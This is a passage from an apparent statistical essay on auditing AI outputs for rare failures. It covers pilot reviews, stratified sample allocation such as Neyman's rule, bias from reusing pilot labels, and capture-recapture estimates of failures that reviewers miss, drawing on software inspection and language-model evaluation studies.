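Once the company has repaired its agent tasks, a second pilot will be much less useful. The remaining 990,000 outputs contain 350 failures, a rate of 0.035%. If the company divided 400 reviews equally among the three remaining strata, about 70% of pilots would find no failures, so the company could not rank the strata. The pilot would be too small to detect that failures are still concentrated in medical questions, which make up 9% of the remaining outputs but account for 51% of the failures.

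### Why the worst stratum looks worse than it is

The stratum with the highest failure rate in the pilot usually has a lower true rate than the pilot suggests, because it ranked first partly by chance.

Suppose a log has ten strata, all with a failure rate of 2%, and a reviewer reads 100 items from each. She will find 2 failures per stratum on average, but by chance some strata will show none and others 4 or 5. The highest of the ten observed rates will average about 4.4%, more than double the true rate.

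With rarer failures, the exaggeration can be larger. If the true failure rate for medical answers is 0.2%, a sample of 100 cannot show it, because one failure gives a rate of 1%. In this case, 18% of pilots find at least one failure, and their observed rate averages 1.1%, more than five times the true rate. The rest find none and underestimate the rate, but they don't draw anyone's attention to medical questions.

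This can make a useless repair look successful. If the company rewrites the instructions for the worst-looking of the ten identical strata and draws another 100 items, the observed rate will fall from 4.4% to about 2% on average, even if the rewrite changed nothing. To measure the rewrite's effect, the company should compare a fresh sample drawn before the rewrite with one drawn afterwards. The same selection effect can bias an estimate that pools the pilot with the main review.

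The exaggeration is small when one stratum's true failure rate is far higher than the others'. Agent tasks have the highest observed rate in almost every pilot of 100 items per stratum, so luck has little effect on their rank, and their observed rate averages close to the true 6.5%.

### Concentration in software

Some of the evidence for looking in the worst places first comes from a long series of software studies. Many engineers quote a version of the Pareto principle, by which 20% of a program's modules contain 80% of its faults. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) tested this and related beliefs on a telecommunications system. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) repeated the tests on three other projects. *A Second Replicated Quantitative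 Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) added five releases of the software for a mobile telephone exchange.

| Study | Faults found before release that were in the worst 20% of modules | Share of the code in those modules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fenton and Ohlsson | 60% | 30% |
| Andersson and Runeson | 63–70% | 25–39% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues | 63–80% | 23–32% |

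The worst modules were somewhat larger than average, but their size explains only part of their share of the faults.

Ranking modules by observed faults exaggerates concentration, for the same reason that the worst stratum looks worse than it is. If 20 faults fell at random on 100 identical modules, the worst 20 modules would hold all of them. Chance alone can't explain the results in the table, because the counts were much higher. One release in Fenton and Ohlsson's study had 1,669 faults in 140 modules, about 12 each. If those faults had fallen at random on equal modules, the worst 20% would have held about 28% of them, less than half the observed share. Five failures in a pilot of ten strata are much weaker evidence of concentration.

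Walkinshaw and Minku (2018), in *Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?*, looked beyond telecommunications and searched the histories of 100 GitHub projects for changes described as bug fixes. On average, the 20% of files that developers fixed most often were involved in about 80% of the fixes. But most fixes changed several files, and fewer than half of the files changed alongside one of the most-fixed files were in the top 20% themselves. Walkinshaw and Minku suspect that the most-fixed files are often not especially defective. Many other files may depend on them, so developers have to adjust them when they repair a fault elsewhere.

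A similar problem could arise in the company's log. Agent tasks might fail because of a faulty search tool that the medical assistant also uses. Failures would then concentrate in agent tasks, which call the tool many times. The pilot would still show reviewers which stratum has the most failures, but a repair limited to agent tasks would not fix the tool, which affects both strata.

### Concentration in language models

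Kim and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that language-model failures can be highly concentrated, and they used that concentration to estimate very low failure rates from fewer runs. They started with templates for grade-school maths problems, such as one about how many of a juggler's balls are blue, and generated about 100,000 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. They then checked which names and numbers appeared in the problems that three small models got wrong.

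In three of these model-template pairs, a single value accounted for more than 80% of the failures. For gpt-oss-20b-low, 82% of the failures on the juggling problem occurred when two sevenths of the golf balls were blue, because the model got the multiplication wrong. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, 86% of the failures on a problem about sweetening coffee occurred when the recipe called for one cup of water. The model converted the cup into 16 teaspoons, which the problem didn't ask for. On another template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures occurred when an area was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

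Those were among the clearest cases. Kim and colleagues also calculated the total variation distance for every name or number that could change in a template. Across 17 pairings of model and template, the most uneven name or number had a distance between 0.21 and 0.98, and in nine pairings it was above 0.85. The lowest value came from a template on which Gemini failed 2.59% of the time, far more often than on its other templates, so Gemini's rarer failures were also more concentrated.

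The scoring method contributed to the pattern. Each answer was the majority vote of up to 24 attempts, which removes occasional mistakes and leaves the ones a model makes repeatedly. Kim and colleagues found that failures became more concentrated as they increased the number of attempts, and they warn that their approach may work less well on single answers, which are what most chatbot users see. They also left out pairings with too few failures to analyse, and they had not tested larger models.

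An ordinary pilot would have missed this concentration even where it was strongest, and nobody sorting maths problems in advance would have created a stratum for two sevenths. Kim and colleagues found it because a program can check maths answers, which let them examine the failures among all the variants. A reviewer can do something similar on a small scale by looking for a feature that the pilot's failures share, such as a particular tool or unit of measurement, and making it a new stratum. The reviewer then has to check on fresh items whether failures are more common in that stratum, since a handful of failures will nearly always have something in common.

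### Pilots compared with past records

A company can also rank its strata without a pilot, by looking at where failures occurred before. Software engineers have tried this much more often than sample-driven inspection. *Where the Bugs Are* (Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell, 2004) used data from earlier releases of an inventory system to predict which files would contain the most faults in the next one, and selected the top 20% of files in each of fifteen releases. *Priority Ranked Inspection* (Kagawa, 2005) chose code for inspection using measures that included user-reported defects, test coverage and the number of changes. In a small exploratory study, the code ranked higher for inspection contained more severe defects.

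BugCache, a more elaborate method, keeps a short list of suspect files. When a fault turns up in an unlisted file, BugCache adds that file and others that developers have often changed with it, and drops some older entries to make room. According to the seminar slides *Bug Cache* (2008), a list of 10% of the files predicted 73–95% of the bugs. In *BugCache for Inspections* (2011), Rahman, Posnett and colleagues confirmed that BugCache helps to focus inspections, but found it not much better than ranking files by the number of bugs already fixed in them. A count of past faults is therefore a fair baseline for a pilot, and harder to outperform than the random choice in Runeson and Thelin's study.

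Past faults are a good guide only if the same places keep failing, and the evidence on this conflicts. In the two releases Fenton and Ohlsson studied, 93% and 77% of the faults found before release were in modules that showed none afterwards. Inspectors who chose modules by their pre-release faults would have checked the wrong ones. The figures were 13–36% in Andersson and Runeson's projects and 2–26% in the five releases that Galinac Grbac and colleagues studied. In those five releases, the correlation between a module's faults before and after release ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The studies also defined "after release" differently. One counted a full year of operation, and another counted only the tests at customers' sites.

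Differences in testing effort may explain much of the conflict. A module that people test heavily will show many faults, and once developers have fixed them, it may be the safest part of the program. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite Wu and others, who gave this explanation for a similar contradiction between two projects by the same developers.

Records of AI failures probably have the same weakness. Users notice when generated code doesn't run, but few can recognise a wrong drug dose, so the company may receive many complaints about coding and hardly any about medical answers. A pilot avoids this bias because the reviewer reads every stratum with the same care, provided she recognises failures equally well in each. It also tests the current model, while complaints may be about one the company has since replaced.

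Past records can contain many more failures than a pilot finds. A year of complaints might include several hundred, while the pilot of 400 finds about 7. I would use the records to decide which strata to create and the pilot to check them, reserving some reviews for strata with no complaints. A pilot of 100 per stratum is enough to reveal a stratum as bad as agent tasks, even if no user has complained about it. For medical questions and coding, 79% of such pilots end in a tie, and then the past records, though biased, may be the only evidence the company has for choosing between them.

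## Dividing the remaining review between strata

After a pilot of 400 reviews, the company has 1,600 left and good reason to think that long agent tasks fail most often. It should look for more failures there, but it also has to review the strata where the pilot found none in order to estimate the failure rate for the whole log. Statisticians have known how to calculate the best division since the 1930s, but the calculation requires the failure rates that the company is trying to estimate.

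### The stratified estimate and its error

Stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ of the $N$ outputs, a share $W_h = N_h/N$. If reviewers read $n_h$ of them at random and a share $\hat p_h$ are failures, the stratified estimate of the overall failure rate is

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h .$$

Because the weights $W_h$ correct for uneven sampling, the estimate is unbiased as long as the company chooses the quotas $n_h$ before it sees any labels. The variance is

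$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \sum_h W_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{S_h^2}{n_h}, \qquad S_h^2 \approx p_h(1-p_h),$$

where $p_h$ is the true failure rate in the stratum and $S_h$ is the standard deviation of its outcomes. The term in brackets is the correction for a finite population, which is again close to 1 in the example.

*Proportional allocation* gives each stratum reviews in proportion to its size, so $n_h = nW_h$ for a budget of $n$. It requires no knowledge of the failure rates. *Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, minimises the variance. Adding one review to stratum $h$ reduces the variance by about $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2$. If this figure is higher in one stratum than in another, moving a review to the first reduces the total, so at the best division the figures are all equal. This gives

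$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_k W_k S_k}.$$

The table applies both rules to the example log with all 2,000 reviews, as if the company knew the true rates, and adds an equal split for comparison.

| | Share of failures | Proportional | Equal | Neyman |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General chat | 7% | 1,400 | 500 | 780 |
| Coding | 10% | 400 | 500 | 498 |
| Medical questions | 18% | 180 | 500 | 448 |
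| Long agent tasks | 65% | 20 | 500 | 274 |
| Standard error, in percentage points | | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| Failures found on average | | 2 | 34 | 19 |

A simple random sample of 2,000 has a standard error of 0.071 percentage points, so proportional allocation hardly improves on it. Stratifying this way removes only the variation between the strata's average rates, and when failures are rare, almost all the variation lies within strata. Neyman allocation does much better, and a proportional sample would need about 5,900 reviews to match it. But the standard error under Neyman allocation, 0.040 percentage points, is still 40% of the failure rate being estimated.

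Neyman allocation puts 39% of the reviews into general chat, which has 7% of the failures, and the 780 chat replies will probably contain none. They are worth reading because general chat is so large. If its failure rate were 0.1% instead of 0.01%, it would hold 700 failures, more than agent tasks do, and only a fairly large sample can make that unlikely. For rare failures, $S_h$ is close to $\sqrt{p_h}$, so the quota is roughly proportional to

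$$W_h\sqrt{p_h} = \sqrt{W_h \times W_h p_h},$$

which is the geometric mean of the stratum's share of the outputs and its contribution to the failure rate. Neyman allocation is therefore a compromise between reading where the outputs are and reading where the failures are. A search for failures would put every review into agent tasks.

The equal split comes close to the best possible result in this example because $W_hS_h$ differs by less than a factor of three across the four strata. General chat is 70 times as large as agent tasks, but its outcomes vary much less. An equal split did much worse in Choi and colleagues' simulated audit of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They sorted 8,000 answers by the model's stated confidence and repeated the audit 5,000 times with 200 human labels each. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points with an equal split, 2.46 with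 proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation using the true variances. By the formula for random sampling, ignoring the strata would have given an error of about 2.8 points. Most of the answers fell into a few confidence bands, so the equal split put many labels in bands that hardly affected the total.

### What the company learns from 100 reviews per stratum

In practice the company doesn't know $S_h$. The obvious remedy is a *plug-in* rule, which calculates the standard deviations from the pilot and uses them in Neyman's formula as if they were the true ones.

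With 100 reviews of each stratum, 77% of pilots find no failures in general chat, coding or medical questions. The estimated standard deviation in each of these strata is then zero, so its quota is also zero. The company would put all 1,600 remaining reviews into agent tasks and count zero failures everywhere else. Its estimate of the overall rate would be about 0.065%, with a calculated 95% interval from about 0.054% to 0.076%. The true rate of 0.1% is above this interval because the calculation omits the 350 failures outside agent tasks.

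The other 23% of pilots aren't much more useful for dividing the remaining reviews. If the pilot finds one failure among the medical questions, the plug-in rule puts nearly 80% of the remaining reviews there. If it finds a single failure in general chat, which happens in 1% of pilots, the rule puts about 97% there. In both cases, the company would review nothing more in any stratum where the pilot found no failures.

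Choi and colleagues describe a simple repair for audits of this kind. After a pilot of ten labels per stratum, they add half a count to each of the two possible outcomes before calculating the rate, so that $x$ failures in $m$ reviews become

$$\tilde p = \frac{x + 0.5}{m + 1}.$$

No estimated standard deviation can then be zero. In the example, a clean stratum gets a working rate of 0.5%. With six failures in agent tasks, the remaining reviews go 68% to general chat, 20% to coding, 9% to medical questions and 3% to agent tasks. This is close to the proportional split of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, because the other three strata have the same working rate and differ only in size.

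Counting the pilot, reviewers would have read 1,193 chat replies, 412 coding answers, 240 medical answers and 155 agent tasks. A sample with those quotas has a standard error of 0.044 points, close to the ideal 0.040. The pilot's results made little difference, because the standard error would have been 0.045 if the company had ignored them and divided the remaining 1,600 reviews in proportion to stratum size. Nearly all of the improvement over 0.069 comes from the rule that every stratum gets at least 100 reviews, which raises the quota for agent tasks from 20 to more than 100. The company could have adopted that rule without a pilot.

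### When a small pilot makes the allocation worse

Economists have studied the same problem in experiments with a treatment group and a control group. The researcher runs a small pilot, estimates how much outcomes vary in each group, and assigns more participants to the group with more variable outcomes. The cautious alternative is an even split, or *balance*, because the two groups count equally in the result. This corresponds to proportional allocation between strata.

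*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2024) analyses pilots that stay small however large the main experiment becomes. They found that plug-in Neyman allocation is then worse than an equal split whenever the two groups' standard deviations are similar enough. With normally distributed outcomes, an equal split is better if the ratio of the standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43 for a pilot of 20, or between 0.81 and 1.23 for a pilot of 50. The range is wider for heavy-tailed outcomes, in one case 0.50 to 2.15 with a pilot of 50. With two groups, knowing the variances exactly can at most halve the variance of the estimate compared with an equal split, but following a misleading pilot can increase it without limit.

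Blackwell and colleagues argued in 2022 that Neyman allocation can perform well even after a small pilot. Cai and Rafi object that the theory behind this claim assumes ever larger pilots, and that the supporting simulations used only normally distributed outcomes. Their own simulations partly support the claim, though. With normal outcomes and a pilot of 20, plug-in allocation raised variance by at most 2.9% and could reduce it by up to 50%, and Cai and Rafi say they would use it in that case. With more extreme distributions, it raised variance by 17% to 26% when the groups were equally variable. The disagreement is therefore largely about which distributions of outcomes researchers should expect.

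A variance is hard to estimate from a small sample when the distribution has high *kurtosis*, meaning that much of its variance comes from rare, extreme values. Most small samples miss those values, and a few contain too many of them. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Cai and Rafi re-examined a savings experiment in the Philippines in which the kurtosis of the changes in savings ranged from 67 to 310. One group's outcomes had about three times the standard deviation of another's, a difference that favours Neyman allocation. Even so, plug-in allocation would have needed pilots of roughly 475 to 1,000 people to beat balance, and for one comparison more than 2,000, which exceeds the 1,777 participants in the whole experiment.

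A rare yes/no outcome is worse. If $Y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, with failure rate $p$, its kurtosis is

$$\frac{E[(Y-p)^4]}{\{p(1-p)\}^2} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3 \approx \frac{1}{p}.$$

This is about 13 for agent tasks, 500 for medical questions, and 10,000 for general chat. Cai and Rafi show that the range of ratios in which balance is better shrinks roughly with $\sqrt{\text{kurtosis}/m}$, where $m$ is the pilot size. For a rare failure, $\text{kurtosis}/m$ is about $1/(mp)$, where $mp$ is the average number of failures in the pilot. A pilot can therefore guide the quotas only if it finds several failures in each stratum it compares. Finding ten in general chat would take about 100,000 reviews.

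Cai and Rafi tested three ways of making the plug-in rule more cautious. The first is to use the rule only if a statistical test shows that the variances differ. The second is to add to each group's estimated standard deviation a fraction of the other group's. The third is to raise the ratio of the standard deviations to a power below 1, which pulls the allocation towards an equal split. Cai and Rafi tentatively preferred the third method in their simulations of continuous outcomes. It does not help with the company's log, where the problem is estimates of exactly zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. The second method does help, because it guarantees both groups a minimum quota.

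### A rule that moves only as far as the pilot justifies

Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, proposes a rule that takes the pilot's uncertainty into account directly. Balance ignores the pilot, and plug-in allocation treats its estimates as exact. Yamin's rule, which he calls Conditional Minimax Regret, works in three steps:

1. Use the pilot to calculate a confidence interval for the standard deviation in each group.
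2. For every possible allocation, work out the largest excess variance it could cause, compared with the ideal allocation, if the true standard deviations were anywhere within those intervals.
3. Choose the allocation for which this worst case is smallest.

With two groups, the rule applies Neyman's formula to the midpoints of the intervals. The allocation stays close to balanced when the intervals are wide and approaches the true Neyman allocation as they narrow. The rule also gives a bound, at a stated confidence, on how much precision the chosen allocation could be losing.

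A rough version for the log applies the midpoint formula to each stratum, using exact 95% intervals. After 100 reviews with no failures, the failure rate could be from zero to 3.6%, and the standard deviation from zero to 0.19. If reviewers find six failures in agent tasks, the company would put 69% of the remaining reviews into general chat and about 2.5% into agent tasks. Adding half a failure gave almost the same split, for the same reason.

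For a total budget of $n$ observations, Yamin recommends a pilot of about $n^{2/3}$, or 100 out of 1,000. He proves that the worst-case performance with this pilot size is within a constant factor of the best that any fixed pilot size could achieve. This result describes how the pilot should grow with the budget, so the exact number is only a rough guide. For the company's 2,000 reviews, the formula gives about 160, or 40 per stratum, and nine in ten such pilots would find no failures outside agent tasks.

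Yamin simulated pilots of 30 to 500 people using data from four field experiments. He measured each rule's loss as the percentage by which its variance exceeded that of the ideal allocation. With a pilot of 30, the plug-in rule had an infinite average loss in six of nine settings. A loss is infinite when every pilot outcome in a group is the same, because the rule then assigns nobody else to that group, just as it assigned no reviews to three of the company's strata. The loss from Yamin's rule never exceeded the loss from balance by more than 0.09 percentage points. With a pilot of 500 in a stratified experiment, his rule achieved 47% of the possible gain, compared with 31% for the plug-in rule.

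The possible gains were small, however. Balance lost less than 1% in the experiments with two groups and at most 5.6% in the stratified one. In the company's log, proportional allocation has nearly three times the variance of Neyman allocation, a loss of almost 200%. A cautious rule that stays near proportional allocation therefore loses little in Yamin's experiments but a lot in the log. His guarantee limits the harm a misleading pilot can do, but it can't supply information the pilot lacks.

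### Counting the pilot's own labels

After the main review, the company has two sets of labels for each stratum, one from the pilot and one from the main review. If the pilot's results determined the quotas, averaging all the labels together, or *pooling* them, biases the estimate.

For example, under the plug-in rule, reviewers find no medical failure in 82% of pilots, so they read no more medical answers and the estimate stays at zero. In the other 18% they find one or occasionally two, and then read so many more medical answers that the estimate falls toward the true rate. Because only the high estimates get corrected, the estimated failure rate for medical questions averages about 0.05% over all pilots, a quarter of the true rate, and the estimate for the whole log averages about 0.07% instead of 0.1%. When the company adds half a failure to each count, every stratum gets more reviews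 whatever the pilot finds, and the overall estimate is only a few percent too low.

Liu and colleagues compare three ways of combining the labels.

*Completion* counts the pilot items as they are and uses only the main review to estimate the rest of the stratum. Choi and colleagues use the same estimator for their two-stage audits. If the pilot read $m_h$ items with failure rate $\hat p_{1h}$, and the main review found a rate $\hat p_{2h}$ among a random sample of the others, the estimate for the stratum is

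$$\frac{m_h\,\hat p_{1h} + (N_h - m_h)\,\hat p_{2h}}{N_h}.$$

This estimate is unbiased because, whatever the pilot's results, the main review is a random sample of the items not read in the pilot. But it gives the pilot very little weight. In general chat, the 100 pilot reviews represent only themselves out of 700,000 replies, so the company would pay for 400 pilot labels and make almost no use of them.

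*Composite* averages the pilot's estimate with the completed one, using weights chosen before anyone sees the pilot's labels. It is also unbiased, since the pilot's results cannot affect the weights. *Pooling* gives every label in a stratum the same weight, which introduces some bias but reduces the random error.

In the log, with half a failure added to each count, Completion has a standard error of about 0.058 points. Giving the pilot a fixed weight of one fifth, in line with its share of the budget, reduces the error to 0.050, and Pooling reduces it to a little over 0.04. With fixed quotas, the company can pool all its labels without bias. For example, it could decide in advance to read 100 outputs from each stratum and divide the rest by stratum size.

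### Learned quotas in tests on AI outputs

Liu and colleagues tested these choices on AI outputs that people had already labelled, so they could compare each estimate with the result of a complete human review. Their main test used AttributedQA, which contains 19 question-answering systems' answers to the same 1,000 questions. Human raters had judged whether the evidence cited for each answer supported it, and an automatic scorer had rated every answer. The researchers sorted each system's answers into ten strata by automatic score and gave every method 250 human labels per system. Methods with a pilot spent 50 of those labels on it.

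Sorting the answers by score already helped a lot. For many of the systems, a random sample without strata had about twice the mean squared error (the average squared difference from the true value) of a proportional stratified sample.

The researchers then tried to improve on proportional allocation without a pilot, using *score-only* quotas. They estimated each stratum's standard deviation as $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)}$, where $\bar s$ is its average score, as though the scores were true probabilities. This reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the answers in the top stratum had scores close to 1, so the formula gave a small standard deviation and the stratum's quota fell from 25 labels to 5. Human raters had rejected 23% of those answers, so the outcomes varied much more than the formula implied.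 An automatic judge that is confidently wrong about a rare failure would distort the allocation in the same way, apart from the errors in its labels.

With a pilot, the researchers could instead learn the quotas from human labels. They based the quotas on how far human labels differed from the automatic scores in each stratum, and took a square root to moderate the differences between strata. Compared with proportional allocation, the learned quotas reduced the error for 14 of the 19 systems when the pilot labels were reused with Pooling, one with Composite and none with Completion.

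The learned quotas beat proportional allocation for 14 of 19 systems, but score-only quotas did better under the same conditions. The researchers spread the first 50 labels proportionally, divided the other 200 by score alone and pooled everything. The score-only quotas then beat proportional allocation for 17 systems and the learned quotas for all 19. The human labels in the pilot had no influence on the score-only quotas, so the improvement from 13 systems to 17 must come from spreading a fifth of the labels proportionally, which gave every stratum a minimum and limited the effect of the scorer's worst mistakes.

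The researchers next tried *shrinkage*, which moves each stratum's learned quota part of the way towards a safer rule by averaging it with either the proportional quota or the score-only one. The table compares each rule with score-only quotas, using Pooling throughout. The last column shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value, as a range across the 19 systems.

| Quotas after the pilot | Systems with a lower error than score-only | Median error relative to score-only | Interval coverage |
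|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score-only | – | 1.00 | 94–95% |
| Learned | 0 of 19 | 1.10 | 75–91% |
| Half learned, half proportional | 8 of 19 | 1.02 | 92–94% |
| Half learned, half score-only | 17 of 19 | 0.93 | 88–94% |

The pilot contained useful information, but it improved the estimates only when combined with the scores. The typical gain was 7%, and it didn't carry over well to other data. On three datasets of human preferences between AI responses, the same combination beat score-only quotas in only one of eight comparisons.

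A method with a smaller average error can still give misleading intervals. Bias from Pooling explains only part of the low coverage. With learned quotas and Composite, which has no bias, the intervals still contained the true value only 85–93% of the time. The estimated variance was right on average because a few very large estimates offset many small ones. But the median estimate was 55–75% of the true variance, so most intervals were too narrow.

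Lower error for individual systems didn't always lead to better decisions either. When the researchers used 250 labels per system to pick the best of the 19, they picked correctly 99.1% of the time with proportional allocation and 97.2% of the time with one-stage score-only quotas, even though the quotas gave more accurate estimates for most individual systems. Liu and colleagues recommend that a team without relevant past labels skip the pilot and start with proportional sampling within score strata.

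The best results for a pilot come from Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), who estimated a model's average benchmark score when its answer to each task varies between attempts, in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*. Each task is in effect a stratum, and the budget is the number of attempts. After a short pilot on every task, they estimated each task's variance with a model that also uses the results of all the other tasks, so a task with only successes in the pilot still has a positive estimated variance. They combined the results of the pilot and the later attempts with weights fixed in advance, so reusing the pilot caused no bias.

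Across 107 pairings of a model and a set of tasks, this reduced the variance by an average of 13% with 8 attempts per task and 34% with 64, compared with giving every task the same number of attempts. It did worse in only one pairing, by at most 2.4%. Knowing the variances exactly would have allowed a reduction of about 60%. The benchmarks had between 19 and 100 tasks, which provided many examples of how success rates vary. A program scored the answers, so each attempt was much cheaper than a human review. Four strata with seven failures between them would provide far less to learn from.

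### Setting quotas for rare failures

None of these experiments involved very rare failures. GPT-5.5 answered 19% of the questions wrongly in the audit by Choi and colleagues, and even the best system in AttributedQA gave unsupported answers 29% of the time. The percentage gains in these experiments therefore can't be used to predict what a company would save at a failure rate of 0.1%. The reasoning about bias still applies, because Completion and fixed weights are unbiased at any failure rate. Learned quotas are even less stable when failures are rare, because a rare outcome has a much higher kurtosis.

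Liu and colleagues' experiments included a mild version of the company's problem. The learned rule they tested reverts to proportional allocation if the estimated standard deviation in any stratum is zero. For one of the preference datasets, with one of the two automatic judges, this happened in every run, so the rule never used the pilot's estimates. With 100 reviews of each stratum in the company's log, the rule would revert to proportional allocation in all but about one pilot in 11,000.

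Rough guesses of the failure rates are a better basis for the quotas, because Neyman's formula depends on the square root of each rate. A guess that is four times too high only doubles the stratum's weight. Suppose the company bases its guesses on complaint records, which overstate failures in coding and understate them in medical answers. It guesses rates of 0.02% for general chat, 0.2% for coding, 0.05% for medical questions and 2% for agent tasks, each wrong by a factor of two to four. The resulting quotas give a standard error of 0.047 points, compared with 0.040 for the ideal quotas and 0.069 for proportional allocation. Because the company sets these quotas before reading anything, it can pool all its labels without bias.

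A guess can also be wrong by a factor of 100, and a minimum quota for each stratum protects against that. Liu and colleagues required at least two labels per stratum at each stage, which is enough to calculate a variance but far too few to find a rare failure. With a minimum of 100 labels, reviewers would find at least one failure about 95% of the time in a stratum with a 3% failure rate. This minimum takes a small share of the budget when there are four strata, but with 50 it would exceed the whole budget, so the company would have to merge some of them.

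The usual confidence interval can be too narrow even with good quotas. Under the ideal Neyman quotas, 29% of samples would contain failures only from agent tasks. The calculated standard error would then be about 0.015 percentage points instead of 0.040, and a typical interval would run from 0.036% to 0.094%, just missing the true rate. The company should therefore report an upper bound for each stratum as well as the overall estimate. If reviewers find no failures in 780 chat replies, the failure rate in general chat could still be as high as 0.38%, or about 2,700 failures in that stratum.

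## Failures that reviewers and automatic judges miss

The upper bounds and quotas above assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. Software inspections found an average of 57% of the defects in code and design documents, according to a literature review cited in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999). If reviewers of AI outputs also caught 57% of failures, 400 clean reviews would provide as much evidence as 228 perfect ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.3% instead of 0.75%.

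### How reviewer errors change the estimate

Suppose reviewers have a sensitivity of $s$, so they flag that share of the failures they read, and a false-positive rate of $f$, so they also flag that share of the sound items. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the share of items they flag is

$$r = s\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

In the company's log, $\theta$ is 0.1%. Reviewers who missed a fifth of the failures but made no other mistakes would report a rate of 0.08%. If they also wrongly flagged one in a thousand sound outputs, they would report 0.18%. When failures are rare, a small false-positive rate can distort the estimate more than a much larger share of missed failures.

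False flags are easy to correct, because a second person can recheck the few outputs that the first reviewer flagged. Missed failures are among the many outputs that the first reviewer passed, and nobody knows which ones to reread. Choi and colleagues point out that if the reviewers' error rates are unknown, one label per output is generally not enough to determine the true failure rate. The company then needs repeated labels, expert rulings on some of the items, or further assumptions.

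One remedy is to plant known failures among the items and count how many the reviewers find. Mills proposed this for software testing in 1972. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that Musa and others later objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. A reviewer who catches 90% of the planted failures may therefore catch a much smaller share of the real ones.

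### Estimating missed failures from two reviewers

*Capture-recapture* needs no planted failures. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are already marked. If most are, the first catch must have included most of the population.

Two reviewers can do the same with failures. They read the same items separately; reviewer A finds $n_A$ failures, B finds $n_B$, and $m$ failures are on both lists. If A is equally likely to notice any failure, then the share of B's finds that A also noticed, $m/n_B$, is an estimate of A's sensitivity. A's sensitivity is also $n_A/F$, where $F$ is the unknown total number of failures. Setting the two equal gives

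$$\frac{m}{n_B} = \frac{n_A}{F} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat F = \frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}.$$

Biologists call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Suppose both reviewers read the same 400 long agent tasks, which contain 26 failures. Reviewer A finds 18 of them, and reviewer B finds 13, including 9 that A also found.

| | B flagged it | B passed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| A flagged it | 9 | 9 |
| A passed it | 4 | unknown |

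The estimated total is $18 \times 13/9 = 26$ failures. Together the reviewers found 22 different failures, so they probably missed 4. The overlap also gives each reviewer's sensitivity. A caught 9 of B's 13 finds, or 69%, and B caught 9 of A's 18, or 50%.

The calculation assumes that both reviewers read the same items, which is easy to arrange. They must also work independently, since reviewers who confer will agree too often. At least one of them must be equally likely to notice every failure, which is rarely true.

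The estimate is also reliable only if every flagged task is a real failure. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 4 tasks (about 1% of the total), with none in common, their lists would grow to 22 and 17 while the overlap stayed at 9. The estimate would then rise from 26 to about 42. Someone should therefore check the flags before calculating the estimate. Briand and colleagues avoided this problem by using documents whose defects they already knew.

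### Why hard failures make the estimate too low

Some failures are obvious, and others are hard for anyone to spot. Two reviewers will both catch the obvious ones, so their lists will overlap heavily and few failures will seem to remain, even if both reviewers missed the hard ones.

Suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of noticing 13 of the 26 failures and only a 10% chance of noticing the other 13. Each finds 13 failures on average, and about 10.7 are on both lists. The estimate is then $13 \times 13/10.7$, or about 16. Together the reviewers have found about 15 different failures, so the formula implies that they missed about one, when they actually missed 11.

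The size of the error follows from how much detectability varies. If reviewers A and B notice failure $i$ with probabilities $a_i$ and $b_i$, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, the expected overlap is $\sum_i a_i b_i$, and the estimate comes out at roughly

$$\hat F \approx \frac{F}{1 + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)/(\bar a\,\bar b)} .$$

The covariance is positive when the same failures are hard for both reviewers to find, and the estimate is then too low. It is negative when the reviewers specialise in different kinds of failure. If a doctor mostly notices medical errors and a programmer mostly notices faulty code, they will rarely find the same failure, and the estimate will be too high.

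A failure that neither reviewer could notice appears on neither list, so the estimate covers only failures that people with their knowledge can recognise. For example, if neither reviewer knows the safe dose of a drug, the estimate leaves out dosing errors that can't be recognised without knowing it.

### Evidence from software inspection

Eick and colleagues introduced capture-recapture to software inspection in 1992. According to Briand and colleagues, Eick's team had no document with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but their impressions couldn't show how accurate the estimates were.

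In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam used a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar errors, and the basic capture-recapture method underestimated the number of errors. They then split the errors into easy and hard groups and estimated each group separately. One way of splitting them reduced the underestimate, while another gave estimates that were too high.

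Briand and colleagues ran a larger test using earlier inspections by software professionals at NASA. Six to eight people had read each of eight requirements documents, which contained 15 to 29 known defects apiece. The researchers formed every possible team of two to six readers and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

| Estimator | Median error, two inspectors | Median error, three inspectors |
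|---|---:|---:|
| All inspectors equally able, all defects equally hard | −36% | −28% |
| Inspectors differ in ability (Lincoln-Petersen, for two) | −45% | −34% |
| Defects differ in difficulty (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

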